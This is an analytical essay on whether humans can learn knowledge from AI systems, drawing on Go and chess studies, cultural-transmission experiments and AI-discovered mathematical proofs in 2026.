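Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues argue in *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) that researchers may have overlooked concepts with no human counterpart because their methods look for familiar ones. Probes look for concepts that people have already labelled, and even when a method starts without labels, researchers often judge it by whether people can name what it found. This is a good reason not to treat the many familiar concepts found so far as a fair sample.

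They also offer a mathematical argument. A layer with only ten on/off units has 1,024 possible states and 2^1024 possible sets of those states. That number has 309 digits, so no one could write a useful description of every set. An idealised network with infinitely many states has more sets than there are finite descriptions, so some sets have no finite description.

The argument shows that indescribable distinctions are possible, but not that any AI uses them. Pierucci and colleagues agree that most of these sets have no meaning in the network, and that only experiments can show whether trained models have alien concepts. Everything a real network computes has at least one finite description, namely its parameters and the rules for using them. The question is whether it also has one short enough for a person to understand and use.

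They propose three signs that a concept has no adequate human counterpart: researchers can reliably find it in a defined set of situations, changing it alters the model's computation or behaviour, and attempts to say what it means give weak or inconsistent answers even though the concept stays stable.

A concept could pass all three tests and still be teachable, because passing would show only that it is hard to describe. The grandmasters learned from examples without anyone naming the concepts, and people can tell many smells apart without having words for them.

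A study of human preferences makes the difference clearer. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, compared how well two kinds of model predict which texts people will favour. One uses only scores on criteria written in words, such as whether a story's rhythm holds when read aloud. The other also learns directly from the texts and people's choices. For votes on short stories on Reddit, the criteria alone gave an AUROC of 0.665, and the full model reached 0.792. Counting from chance, the criteria captured

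(0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) ≈ 57%

of what the full model could predict. Increasing the number of criteria from 8 to 144 had raised their AUROC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the researchers estimated that further criteria would take it only to 0.668.

The same method could help separate the part of an AI's advantage that a written lesson can convey from the part that it can't. But in this study, an AI judge read the criteria and scored the texts. People might be worse at applying some criteria, such as how widely a joke will spread, so researchers would have to repeat the test with human readers. The remaining 43% also doesn't measure alien knowledge, because it comes from people's own preferences. If people share tastes that they can't put into words, as Spangher and colleagues suspect, then some inexpressible knowledge is human.

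### What would settle the question

The optimistic view would gain support if better teaching kept raising the learnable share across a broad sample of concepts not chosen for being teachable. The strongest support would come from people learning concepts that earlier learners had failed to learn. A high share on a few chosen concepts is much weaker evidence, because even an AI whose concepts were mostly alien to people could have some that are easy to teach.

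Evidence for an alien concept would have to rule out ordinary explanations. The concept should appear in several separately trained networks, and removing it should make their results worse. Other networks should be able to learn it from examples, which would show that the examples contain enough information. Many experts should fail to learn it from examples, explanations and dialogue, even with plenty of time. Each failed method would make it more likely that people cannot learn the concept, but would not prove it.

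Researchers would also need to check whether the obstacle is memory or calculation. In pilot versions of their game, Brinkmann and colleagues found that people could not learn or pass on strategies that required long, precise sequences of actions. People can understand a long list of moves, and a written copy would probably have solved the problem.

A study could test some learners with notes and a calculator, and others without. If the aids close the gap, people can understand the idea but can't carry it out in their heads. A grandmaster who isn't allowed notes during a game still couldn't use the idea, but a doctor or a mathematician might be able to write it down.

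## Tracking whether the knowledge spreads and lasts

Experts who learn something in a study may later forget it, think it too risky to use in an important game, or have no way to pass it on. In Go and chess, researchers can check whether the knowledge spreads and lasts, because archives hold decades of professional games and a strong program can score every move by the same standard. However, nobody chose at random which professionals would learn from AI, so other changes could explain an improvement in their play.

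### Go before and after open programs

When AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, other professionals could study its moves but not the analysis behind them. DeepMind later published 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself, also without analysis. The open-source program Leela Zero appeared in October 2017, and developers built study tools around it. These tools show the program's candidate moves, the estimated chance of winning after each, and the predicted continuation. Players can also enter their own moves and see the program's replies.

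Shin and colleagues compared these periods using the Human–AI Gap, which measures how much worse a player's move is than the program's. They averaged each Korean professional's gap over the first 50 moves of every game in a month. They then estimated the trend, adjusting for each player's usual level so that a change in who was playing would not look like a change in skill. The gap hardly changed after the AlphaGo match, but it fell markedly once players had Leela Zero and its study tools. Their play from move 51 to move 140 did not improve.

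The researchers conclude that players learned from the AI's reasoning and not from its moves alone. They use "reasoning" to mean evaluations and lines of play, since these programs explain nothing in words. But the dates don't clearly separate the two kinds of learning. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) dates the first such public program, Leela, to February 2017. Players could therefore have analysed games with Leela during the last eight months of the period when they supposedly had only AlphaGo's moves. The open programs also gave them unlimited practice, which may have helped as much as the analysis.

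Leela Zero was also one of the programs players learned from, and the study used it to score their play. A player who copied its moves would score better even where those moves were mistakes. In 2023, Shin and colleagues scored play with a different program, KataGo, and found a similar improvement, so Leela Zero's quirks are unlikely to explain all of it.

### The players who were in the army

South Korean men must serve 18 to 24 months in the military before they turn 29. During that time, Go professionals can enter about one tournament a month, and they have neither the time nor the computers to study with AI. Shin and colleagues used this to compare players who could learn from the programs with players who could not. The second group were in the army when the programs appeared and had no access for at least six months. The researchers estimated β in

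gap = player's level + month's level + β × A + error

where A is 1 for players with access in the months after the release and 0 otherwise. β therefore measures how much more the gap changed for players with access than for soldiers, and a negative value means that access helped. The estimates below are in percentage points, and each compares a later period with the months before AlphaGo's match.

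| Period | β | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| After AlphaGo, before Leela Zero | −0.076 | 0.133 | −0.34 to 0.18 |
| After Leela Zero | −0.278 | 0.094 | −0.46 to −0.09 |
| Both periods together | −0.157 | 0.099 | −0.35 to 0.04 |

After Leela Zero's release, players with access improved more than the soldiers did, by 0.278 percentage points in the chance of winning per move. Each player makes 25 of the first 50 moves, so the difference adds up to about 7 percentage points over those moves.

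This is the best evidence that the programs caused some of the improvement, because a change that affected all professionals equally would cancel out. Players may still have learned from AlphaGo's moves, since the estimate for the first period is so uncertain that its interval includes −0.278, the effect found in the second.

Military service could also make players worse for reasons unrelated to AI. To check, the researchers compared players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo's match, with players who did not. The difference was 0.081 points and not statistically significant. But the margin of error is about 0.18 points, so service itself could still account for part of the later effect.

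Other features of the comparison would make access to AI look less useful than it was. Soldiers still played an occasional tournament and could pick up new openings from their opponents. They were also young, and young professionals gained the most from AI, so with access the soldiers might have improved more than the others did.

### How large the improvement was, and who gained

A broader study, *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023), gives a larger estimate. The researchers scored 749,190 moves, 30 from each of 24,973 major games played between 2015 and 2019. Before the first public program, professionals' moves were on average 2.47 points worse than the program's. Afterwards, this gap shrank by an average of 0.756 points, or about 31%, and at its largest the improvement was 1.3 points. Professionals are not allowed to use programs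 during matches, so the change reflects what they learned beforehand. They made fewer moves that lost 10 points or more, and the worst mistake in a typical game became smaller.

The 31% is not a reliable measure of how much of the gap people can learn, because the calculation has no untaught group for comparison. It also covers only 30 moves of a game that typically lasts more than 200. Since players did not improve in the middle game, the share for whole games would be smaller.

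Younger professionals improved more than older ones. The researchers suggest that younger players are more open to new technology and better able to use it, though they may also have more time to study and fewer habits to unlearn. Professionals at every skill level improved. The weaker ones gained somewhat more, but they also started further behind and had more room to improve. Comparing the share of the gap that each group closed would show whether the weaker players really learned more.

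People who have access to an AI program can still use it badly. Riedl and Bogert, in *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, studied 52,000 players on a large online chess platform. The players were far more likely to ask for AI feedback after a success than after a failure. Feedback on failures improved their later play, while feedback on successes made it worse.

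### Memorised openings or understanding?

Since the improvement came early in the game, professionals might simply have memorised the programs' openings. Shin and colleagues tested this in a 2023 study of games from 1950 to 2021. The quality of professional moves changed relatively little in the 66 years before AlphaGo's match, then rose sharply.

Players also began to try new things earlier in the game. For each game, the researchers identified the first move that made the sequence of moves so far different from every earlier game in their records. This move tends to come later as the records grow, because players have more old games to repeat. After 2016 and 2017, it suddenly came earlier.

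New moves also became much better. Before the strong programs appeared, new moves were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, new moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, so the gap narrowed to about 0.09 points.

To separate memory from understanding, the researchers looked at three kinds of moves that players were unlikely to have memorised, and found that all three had improved. The first was the roughly 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice. The second was moves 21 to 50, by which point 99% of games had left all known sequences. The third was replies to an opponent who had been the first to depart from KataGo's recommended moves, which would have taken the player out of any memorised sequence.

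None of these tests fully rules out memory. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice may be its second choice, or the first choice of another program. Players can also use the study tools to prepare answers to an opponent's likely mistakes. And Go players learn standard corner sequences, called joseki, which they can use at move 30 even when the position on the whole board is new.

Time saved in the opening could also explain some of the improvement. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi and colleagues report that professionals now spend less time on standard corner sequences and more on later parts of the game. A player who plays the opening quickly from memory can think longer at move 40 and play better there without understanding more than before.

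Even so, memory alone doesn't explain well why the players improved in all three tests. They probably learned some general ideas about the opening as well as particular moves. Their play did not improve after move 50, which suggests that those ideas don't extend that far into the game. Positions in the middle game seldom repeat and depend heavily on calculation, so general principles may be harder to find there or less useful.

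Professionals can also change how they play without understanding why. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) gives an example from before there were strong Go programs. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, a particular eighth move was becoming more popular and had a respectable win rate. In 1996, Go Seigen, one of the greatest players of the century, called it poor, and it vanished from professional games. If players follow an admired person this readily, they may do the same with a program. How often players choose a move is therefore weaker evidence of learning than how well they continue after it.

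### Less variety

As professionals learned from the programs, their openings became more alike. Choi and colleagues examined corner sequences (the first eight alternating moves in a corner) in professional games from 2003 to 2021. Before 2017, the four most common sequences made up 8% to 13% of the total. Soon after the first program became public, the top four made up as much as 37%. One sequence that players had almost never used rose to 18.7%.

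The researchers also calculated the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how concentrated a market is:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

Each s is the share of one sequence. If players used N sequences equally often, the index would be 1/N. The index rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, so the variety fell from the equivalent of 200 equally common sequences to 20.

The strongest players changed the most. Between 2003 and 2021, the ten leading sequences rose from 4.0% to 66.8% of play among the top tenth of professionals, and from 2.5% to 52.6% among the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues argue that top players are better at working out why an unexplained move is good and how to continue after it. This is consistent with their finding that weaker professionals' moves improved more, since a strong player can adopt many new sequences and gain only a little from each.

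The loss of variety is compatible with the rise in new moves, because players can combine a few popular corner sequences into many new whole-board positions.

Beheim analysed 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024 and found a much smaller change, with AI having only a modest, short-lived effect on the distribution of opening moves. His analysis focused on the first two moves, where players have few sensible choices and the programs mostly agree with tradition. The programs could change more in the corner sequences that follow.

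Another reason he offers for the recent decline in variety is that professionals now play in a few large communities instead of many small ones, so a good idea reaches everyone sooner. This could explain a gradual decline. It explains less convincingly why the concentration of corner sequences jumped suddenly in 2017, after being low and stable for about 15 years.

Less variety isn't necessarily a loss, since the abandoned moves may have been worse. But players who all learn from similar programs will also share those programs' mistakes, and a judge trained in the same way may not notice them. The players may also forget older ideas that would still be useful against people. A study of how much players have learned should measure the variety of their play as well as its quality.

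### More complicated positions

Professionals now leave more of the board unsettled than earlier generations did. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured this as "strategic tension". They had KataGo predict who would end up owning each part of the board, then added a stone at a random point and looked at which predictions changed together. For any two groups of stones or contested areas, i and j, the strength of the link is

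w(i, j) = e^(−d/L) × |average of ΔᵢΔⱼ| × √(EᵢEⱼ) / 19

Here d is the distance between i and j, and L is a typical range of influence, which shrinks as the board fills. Δ is the change in predicted ownership after the extra stone. E depends on how exposed a group is or how large an area is, and 19 is the width of the board.

The tension is the largest eigenvalue of the table of all these links, and it grows when many parts of the board depend on one another. In a position with ten groups where every link has strength w, the tension is w if the groups form five separate pairs and 9w if each group affects all the others. In the second case, a single move can change the prospects of every group.

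Cerioli and colleagues calculated the tension in professional games from 1980 to 2026, using about 150 games for each four-year period. Tension was fairly stable until 2007, rose from 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and has since stayed above its old level. Since 2016, the tension in professional games has been close to that in Leela Zero's own games.

The researchers argue that better play alone doesn't explain this, because tension falls as players get stronger. Tension is highest in beginners' games because beginners start many clumsy fights and leave weak groups everywhere. Even random moves produce high tension. The argument is good, but it shows only that the professionals' style changed, not that AI caused the change.

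The rise that began in 2008 counts against the view that AI caused the change. Cerioli and colleagues point out that it coincided with early programs such as Crazy Stone. But according to Bilalić and colleagues, Crazy Stone was rated only about 2000, when the best human players were close to 4000. Professionals are unlikely to have learned much from a program so much weaker than they were. Something else probably started the rise, and it may have continued after 2016. Only two of the four-year periods fall between 2008 and 2015, too few to predict what would have happened without AlphaGo.

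The study's title also overstates its evidence. Cerioli and colleagues looked at positions where both sides still had a reasonable chance of winning, and counted a move as an error if it lost at least three points of territory by KataGo's estimate. Professionals made almost no errors in the first 40 moves. Their error rate was about 5% to 10% between moves 80 and 150, and approached 15% between moves 170 and 190. Across all these positions, their error rate was 4.4%, compared with 2.1% for a mixed group of Go programs.

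These figures cover only professionals since 2016, so they can't show whether these players handle complicated positions better than their predecessors did. The lack of improvement in moves 51 to 140 in the Korean data suggests they may not. Professionals seem to have learned to enter such positions, but not necessarily to play them well. Fatigue and time pressure may also increase errors.

The choice of positions greatly affects the measured error rates. When the researchers included every position, the programs appeared to make errors on 21% of their moves and the professionals on 5%. Programs that are winning easily give away points to stay safe, and programs that are losing badly often keep playing hopeless moves when a person would resign.

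### Why chess had no similar jump

Bilalić and colleagues looked for sudden breaks in the improvement of top chess players from 1985 to 2021. They followed each year's 20 highest-rated players, along with the top 20 aged under 20 and the top 20 aged over 65. The top 20 overall improved gradually, with no period of especially rapid improvement and no clear jump when neural-network programs arrived. The juniors showed a jump in about 1999. The seniors improved from the mid-2010s, but that was before the new programs, and the earlier data on seniors were sparse.

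Among the top players, accuracy rose with the strength of the best available program (correlation 0.75). This is weak evidence that the programs caused the improvement, because any two things that rise over the same four decades will be correlated.

Magnus Carlsen called AlphaZero his hero and said it had changed his style. From July 2018 to October 2020, he went 125 games without a loss. His moves in 2018 and 2019 were among his most accurate, but they did not quite match his peak of 2012 and 2013. A player can adopt new ideas without scoring higher for accuracy, and the ideas may still help by giving opponents unfamiliar problems.

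The most convincing reason for the contrast with Go is that chess players could already learn from superhuman programs before neural-network programs arrived. By the mid-2000s, the best chess programs were rated about 3050, compared with 2850 for the best people, and the neural-network programs added fewer than 30 points at first. In Go, the best programs went from far below the professionals to far above them within a few years. The Go studies therefore measure what players gained from their first superhuman programs, rather than from a somewhat better one as in the chess study.

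If this is right, the chess equivalent of Go's 2017 is the late 1990s, when programs first rivalled the best players. The juniors did improve suddenly then. But the internet and large game databases became widely available at about the same time, and chess has no comparison like the Korean army to separate their effects. The closest comparison comes from a study by Gaessler and Piezunka, which Choi and colleagues discuss. Western European players could buy chess computers from 1977, but Soviet players could not until 1989. The computers helped weaker players and those with few chances to train, but they were not yet good enough to teach the best players.

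A ceiling effect may also contribute. Some top players reach 97% accuracy over a year, which leaves little room for a higher score. But Stockfish's rating is still about 700 points above Carlsen's, so players have plenty left to learn, even if learning it would barely raise their accuracy scores.

Bilalić and colleagues also left out the first ten moves of each game because players at this level know them as theory. The improvement in Go was largest in the opening, so the chess study may have missed an effect from new opening ideas. The chess study also covers a much narrower group of players than the Go studies, but this is unlikely to explain the whole contrast because Go professionals improved at every level of skill.

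The study may also have ended too soon. Leela Chess Zero became available in 2018, and Stockfish added a neural network in 2020. In 2020 and 2021, top players and juniors made worse moves, perhaps because of faster time limits and online play during the pandemic. This drop could have hidden a small benefit from the new programs.

### Passing a discovery on without the machine

Go programs are still available, so each new player can learn from them directly. We therefore can't tell from the records whether people would keep the knowledge without the programs. Brinkmann and colleagues tested this with their laboratory game, in which the best strategy is to accept early losses for larger rewards later.

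They placed 1,155 people in 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the groups, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines that had worked out the best strategy. All later players were human. Each of them saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one as a teacher. They watched the teacher solve four puzzles, copied each solution and then tried the puzzle alone. Afterwards, they solved new puzzles for the next generation to learn from, so copying particular moves was not enough.

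People did not know which of the possible teachers were machines, but 90% of those in the second generation chose a machine. By the fifth generation, every player's chain of teachers led back to a machine. In 9 of the 15 groups, at least one person in each generation used the best strategy. The other six groups learned it and later lost it. With only 15 groups, the true share that would keep the strategy could be anywhere from about 32% to 84%.

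In the groups without machines, one person out of 600 discovered the strategy and passed it on to only four others. In the groups that began with machines, 30% to 50% of people stated the strategy in writing, even though they knew the next generation would not see what they wrote. This is good evidence that they understood the strategy, since they could describe it as well as use it.

The advantage over the all-human groups seems to have shrunk over time, from about 405 points in the second generation to 229 in the fifth (95% interval: 72 to 407). The estimates are too imprecise to show how fast the knowledge was fading, and the experiment ended too early to show whether the advantage would level off.

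Brinkmann and colleagues propose three conditions for a machine's discovery to have a lasting effect on how people solve problems. It must be hard enough to find that people rarely discover it themselves. People must be able to learn it and teach it to others. It must also be clearly better than existing solutions, so that people choose to learn it. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, easily meets the first condition but not yet the second, so the researchers describe it as a tool that has not yet changed how people think about protein folding.

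They also ran a computer simulation, in which machines had a lasting benefit only when the strategy was very hard for people to discover and moderately hard to pass on. People did not need machines to find a strategy that was too easy, and they lost one that was too hard to teach. The benefit also depended on learners choosing the most successful teacher. When they chose a teacher at random, adding machines made no difference.

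An earlier experiment shows how easily a discovery can disappear. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues, 2022) used a similar game with chains of eight players, each of whom saw only the previous player's solution. In half of the chains, the second player was an algorithm that was more willing than people to accept a large early loss.

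In puzzles where avoiding such losses was a mistake, the next person scored about 31 points more than their counterpart in an all-human chain. The person after that scored about 13 points more, which was not statistically significant, and later people showed no sign of a benefit. People did not know that the solution came from an algorithm, but they copied about 17% fewer moves from it than from a human solution with the same score. They seem to have dropped the moves that looked like losses.

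Several differences could explain why the knowledge lasted longer in the later experiment. In that experiment, people could choose the best of five teachers, they saw several demonstrations of the same general idea, and the machines were clearly better than the human players. In the 2022 experiment, the researchers deliberately made the algorithm about as good as a person, so learners had less reason to overcome their dislike of early losses. Each strategy also passed through only one person at each step, so a single poor learner could end it.

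Korean military service could provide a similar test for Go. Some professionals studied with Go programs for years before entering the army, where they no longer could. If their opening moves stayed as good as before, they had kept what they learned. If the moves slowly got worse, professional play may depend on regular practice with the programs. Researchers would need to compare these players with others who served before 2016, because a long break from study could make anyone worse.

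## Measuring the gap in mathematics, where understanding has no score

After a person studies Go or chess with a program, the program can score every move they make. A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, but there is no measure of whether mathematicians have understood it. In 2026, AI systems began to prove major results faster than people could read the proofs.

### What a checked proof leaves out

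Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and their proofs as code. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. People still have to confirm that the code states the right theorem.

Lean checks whether a proof is correct, not whether anyone understands it. The Indian Express reports that in September 2026 Claude, Anthropic's AI model, translated a known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean. Experts have understood a proof of the theorem since the 1990s. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Its Lean version has 17 million lines. In *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (Associated Press, 2026), Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, said that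 a proof the computer accepts will very probably satisfy him too, but that he did not yet understand this one.

A written explanation can also describe a different argument from the one the computer checked. The Indian Express mentions a preprint that found this kind of mismatch in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. A mathematician who studied the written explanation could then understand an argument that Lean had never checked.

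Mathematicians also have far more to read than before. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 AI-generated papers on 372 open problems, and *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes mathematicians around the world trying to digest them. OpenAI withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. 300 of the remaining 719 had their main result formalised in Lean.

### The unit distance disproof

People have absorbed some of the results of 2026 far more fully than others. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture is among the best understood. Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives slightly more than n pairs. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture.

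In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, nine mathematicians (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) rewrote the proof in a few pages and explained why people had missed it. A grid point (a, b) can represent the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1, so the grid is also a number system with its own primes. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose another number system and take more and more points from it. Will Sawin, one of the nine, showed that this gives roughly Erdős's count in any system, so there was no sign that changing systems would help. The AI instead kept the region bounded and used a sequence of number systems with more and more dimensions, then projected the points onto the plane. Its proof relied on many suitable primes, but Sawin noticed that one was enough.

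It is less clear whether the AI had knowledge that experts lacked, because most of the ingredients were already in the literature. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the same group would have found the counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent on the AI's proof. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for one and thought of using more dimensions, but the approach seemed too daunting to pursue. Part of the performance gap therefore came from patience and a willingness to doubt Erdős, which resemble a chess program's search more than its knowledge.

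### The Jacobian counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which use polynomials to turn one list of complex numbers into another. A map is locally invertible if distinct nearby inputs always give different outputs. The conjecture was that every locally invertible polynomial map is invertible everywhere. In July, mathematicians working with Claude Fable found a counterexample in three variables.

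The counterexample is very quick to check. A standard calculation gives −2 everywhere, which proves that the map is locally invertible. But the inputs (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both give (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map as a whole is not invertible. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, date their computer-checked version to the day of the announcement.

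The calculation doesn't explain why such a map exists. About 1,300 coefficients have to cancel, which looks like an enormous coincidence. The mathematician Terence Tao tried to make it look less like one in his blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026).

His explanation starts with multiplication. The cubic (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) is a linear polynomial times a quadratic one in three ways, because any of its three factors can be the linear one. A map that multiplies a linear polynomial by a quadratic one therefore gives the same output for several inputs. Locally, though, the factors can be recovered from the product. If the linear factor has the root 1 and the quadratic has the roots 2 and 3, then after a small change the root near 1 must still belong to the linear factor. This works as long as the two polynomials share no root, which Tao guarantees by imposing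 an equation on their coefficients.

The remaining step is to restrict the inputs to a set that is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. There are essentially three kinds of slice to try, and only one works. Tao confirms this by calculation but says he has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation. He therefore explains two of the three properties the counterexample needs and identifies the one that still lacks a full explanation. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, take a different approach and explain which combinations of variables appear in the formula, but not the numbers in front of them.

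### A faster algorithm and a very long proof

3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and researchers in a branch of computer science had assumed that nobody could lower the exponent. Claude found an algorithm that lowers it. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) then simplified, strengthened and extended that algorithm. The new version takes about n^1.9992 steps, and a related method finds the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network in about n^2.9995 steps instead of n³. For a billion numbers, the 3SUM improvement saves less than 2% of the steps, ignoring constant factors, so nearly all of its value is in the idea.

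The algorithm multiplies two tables of numbers when only some entries of the result are needed. It modifies an older multiplication method by leaving out the operations needed only for unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had already tried this strategy with other multiplication methods, without success. They learned from Claude that it works with a method based on an identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981.

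The Riemann proof is at the other end of the range. Alpöge released the Lean code with a four-page announcement. TechRadar's *Claude helps Anthropic mathematician solve a 167-year-old math problem* notes that there was no version written for people, and that an early draft ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading that draft at ten pages a day would take about 68 years. Alpöge said he was presenting the argument before mastering much of the mathematics around it. He hopes to simplify and explain the argument himself, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

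### Time to a human-written account

When mathematicians publish their own account of a proof soon after it appears, they have probably understood at least some of it. Tao's post on the Jacobian counterexample is dated a day after the announcement, and the nine mathematicians published their account of the unit distance proof in the same month as the result. The Riemann proof had no such account when Alpöge released it.

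But public dates can be misleading. OpenAI had asked mathematicians to check the unit distance proof before announcing it, so those mathematicians had a head start. The delay also depends on how many people want to read a proof. Victor Wang, another of the nine, says checking might have been harder if the rewritten argument had been a little longer, because people might have been less willing to spend time on the details. Many of OpenAI's October papers may go years without a human account because nobody has chosen to write one, even if the ideas are easy.

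An explanation published under a person's name may also owe a lot to AI. Tao discussed the Jacobian problem with a chatbot and used it to confirm several calculations. That doesn't cast doubt on his understanding, but a less careful author could publish a good explanation without understanding the mathematics.

### Reduction in length

Mathematicians often shorten a proof once they see which parts matter, as Sawin did when he replaced many primes with one. Length is easy to measure, but people can shorten a proof in many ways without understanding anything better.

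Karingula and Lovett (2026) published a simpler argument, *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, in the same month as Alman and Vassilevska Williams. It proves less because they did not try to find the best exponents, and it relies on existing results for several steps. A large group of AI agents explored possible simplifications, and the two researchers refined the proof with ChatGPT and Codex. They directed and checked the work, so they may understand the proof very well, but we can't tell from its length how much of the insight was theirs.

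The count also depends on who wrote the proof and in what form. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line Lean version of the unit distance proof, while another system's version has about 33,000 lines. The difference reflects how the two systems write code. The shortest text about the Riemann proof is Alpöge's four-page note, which doesn't explain the whole argument.

A shorter proof can be harder to learn from. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Tao warns that AI can polish a proof until the difficult steps look as routine as the easy ones. Human authors tend to leave signs of where they struggled, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, so readers know where to slow down.

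### Reuse in a new result

People who can use an idea to prove something new have learned more than people who can only repeat it. About a week after OpenAI announced the unit distance disproof, *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (Bloom, Sawin and colleagues, 2026) used the disproof's central idea to settle another of Erdős's problems. The conjecture was about how many different sums and products can be made from pairs of numbers in a set of n numbers, and it said that at least one of these counts must always be close to n². For example, the numbers from 1 to n have few sums but many products, while the powers of 2 have few products but many sums. The paper constructs sets of real numbers for which both counts are substantially smaller than n², again by using number systems with more and more dimensions.

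They report that they used GPT-5.5 Pro as a sounding board early on and that it suggested one short lemma, but that people produced nearly all of the main ideas. This is the best evidence in any of these cases that mathematicians learned something they could use. It doesn't show much about how far the idea had spread, because Bloom and Sawin had both helped rewrite the original proof.

The same result shows why reuse is becoming a weaker sign. In *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro*, Huang (2026) told the model that the conjecture was false and asked for a proof. The model had no web access, and OpenAI had released it before Bloom and colleagues published their proof. It succeeded in seven of eight attempts, and two of the seven proofs used a substantially different construction. A mathematician could therefore publish a new application of an idea that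 an AI had found and carried out.

Huang's prompts did not include the unit distance proof either, so the model reached the second result without a lesson from the first. People might sometimes do the same, so to show that a lesson caused the reuse, researchers would need to know how often mathematicians solve the new problem without the lesson.

### Predicting which variants hold

Someone who understands why a method works should also be able to say where it will fail. Sawin did this for the unit distance method by explaining why it fails on another Erdős problem that looks closely related, finding how few different distances n points can have. Each suitable prime can at least double the relevant count in the unit distance problem, but in the distinct distances problem a prime of size q multiplies the benefit by only 1 + 1/q. For q = 101, that is about 1.01, which is too little to make up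 for the other losses. His argument does not rule out a different approach.

A later result supports a similar prediction by Bloom and colleagues, who noted that the sum-product conjecture might still be true in number systems with a limited number of dimensions. Lemley and Chew (2026), in *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions*, proved that the earlier construction cannot produce a counterexample in any single number system of the relevant kind. The conjecture could still fail there for another reason.

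Asking people to make a prediction tests understanding better than length or speed does, because the answer isn't in the proof. For the Jacobian counterexample, a teacher could ask what changes when someone picks a different kind of slice. With all three kinds, the multiplication map is locally invertible and some outputs come from several inputs, but only one kind is equivalent to ordinary space. Someone who had only checked the formula would have no way to know this.

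A correct yes-or-no prediction can still be a lucky guess, and an experienced mathematician may answer correctly from general knowledge of the field. Test takers could also get the answers from AI. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes Tsimerman describing an oracle that can decide any statement but cannot make definitions. He says a mathematician would immediately ask it a thousand questions. The answers would show which variants hold but not why. A test should therefore ask for reasons and not allow AI.

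### Is understanding what mathematics produces?

Mathematicians disagree about how much it matters if nobody understands a correct proof. One with 45 years' experience argues in Nautilus that mathematics loses its value if people don't know why it works, because then they cannot apply it. The essay's example is faster MRI scans, which came from a new understanding of how to reconstruct an image from fewer measurements.

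The claim is too strong. Mathematicians have proved many results that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and a correct proof of the hypothesis would establish all of them, even if nobody understood the proof. Understanding matters when mathematicians want the method as well as the theorem. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, expects that a proof they understood would complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics.

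Tao argues, more carefully, that solving problems used to bring other benefits, including new techniques, trained students and better textbooks, so mathematicians could use solved problems as a rough measure of all of these. AI can produce solutions without those benefits, so Tao wants mathematicians to count a problem as finished only when people have verified the proof, explained it clearly, absorbed it and made it part of the standard theory.

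Others emphasise what they can now do. Abhishek Saha, a mathematician in London, spent a day with GPT-5.5 Pro on work that would once have taken weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. He compares his new role to conducting an orchestra. His experience is compatible with Tao's view if the time saved goes into understanding, but his example measures only the time. Opinions are also changing quickly. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields Medallist, described AI in December 2025 as useful mainly for writing and transcription. By August 2026, he was saying that the best models surpassed him on some tasks.

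Timothy Gowers, another Fields Medallist, fears that the literature could grow enormously while the community of people who understand it disappears. Kirwin Hampshire thinks something would be lost even if people understood everything, because the search for new mathematics was itself a spiritual experience. Measuring what people learn could not resolve Hampshire's objection, but researchers could track whether Gowers's fear is coming true.

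### Could AI also become the better explainer?

Many of these arguments assume that explaining proofs will remain a job for people. Koberda and Kontorovich (2026) drop that assumption in *The Dialectical Theorem*, a written conversation from October. They suppose that AI alone can solve any problem that people and AI could solve together, and that it explains its work better than any person. They don't believe AI has reached this point in research, but Kontorovich thinks it is probably already the better teacher.

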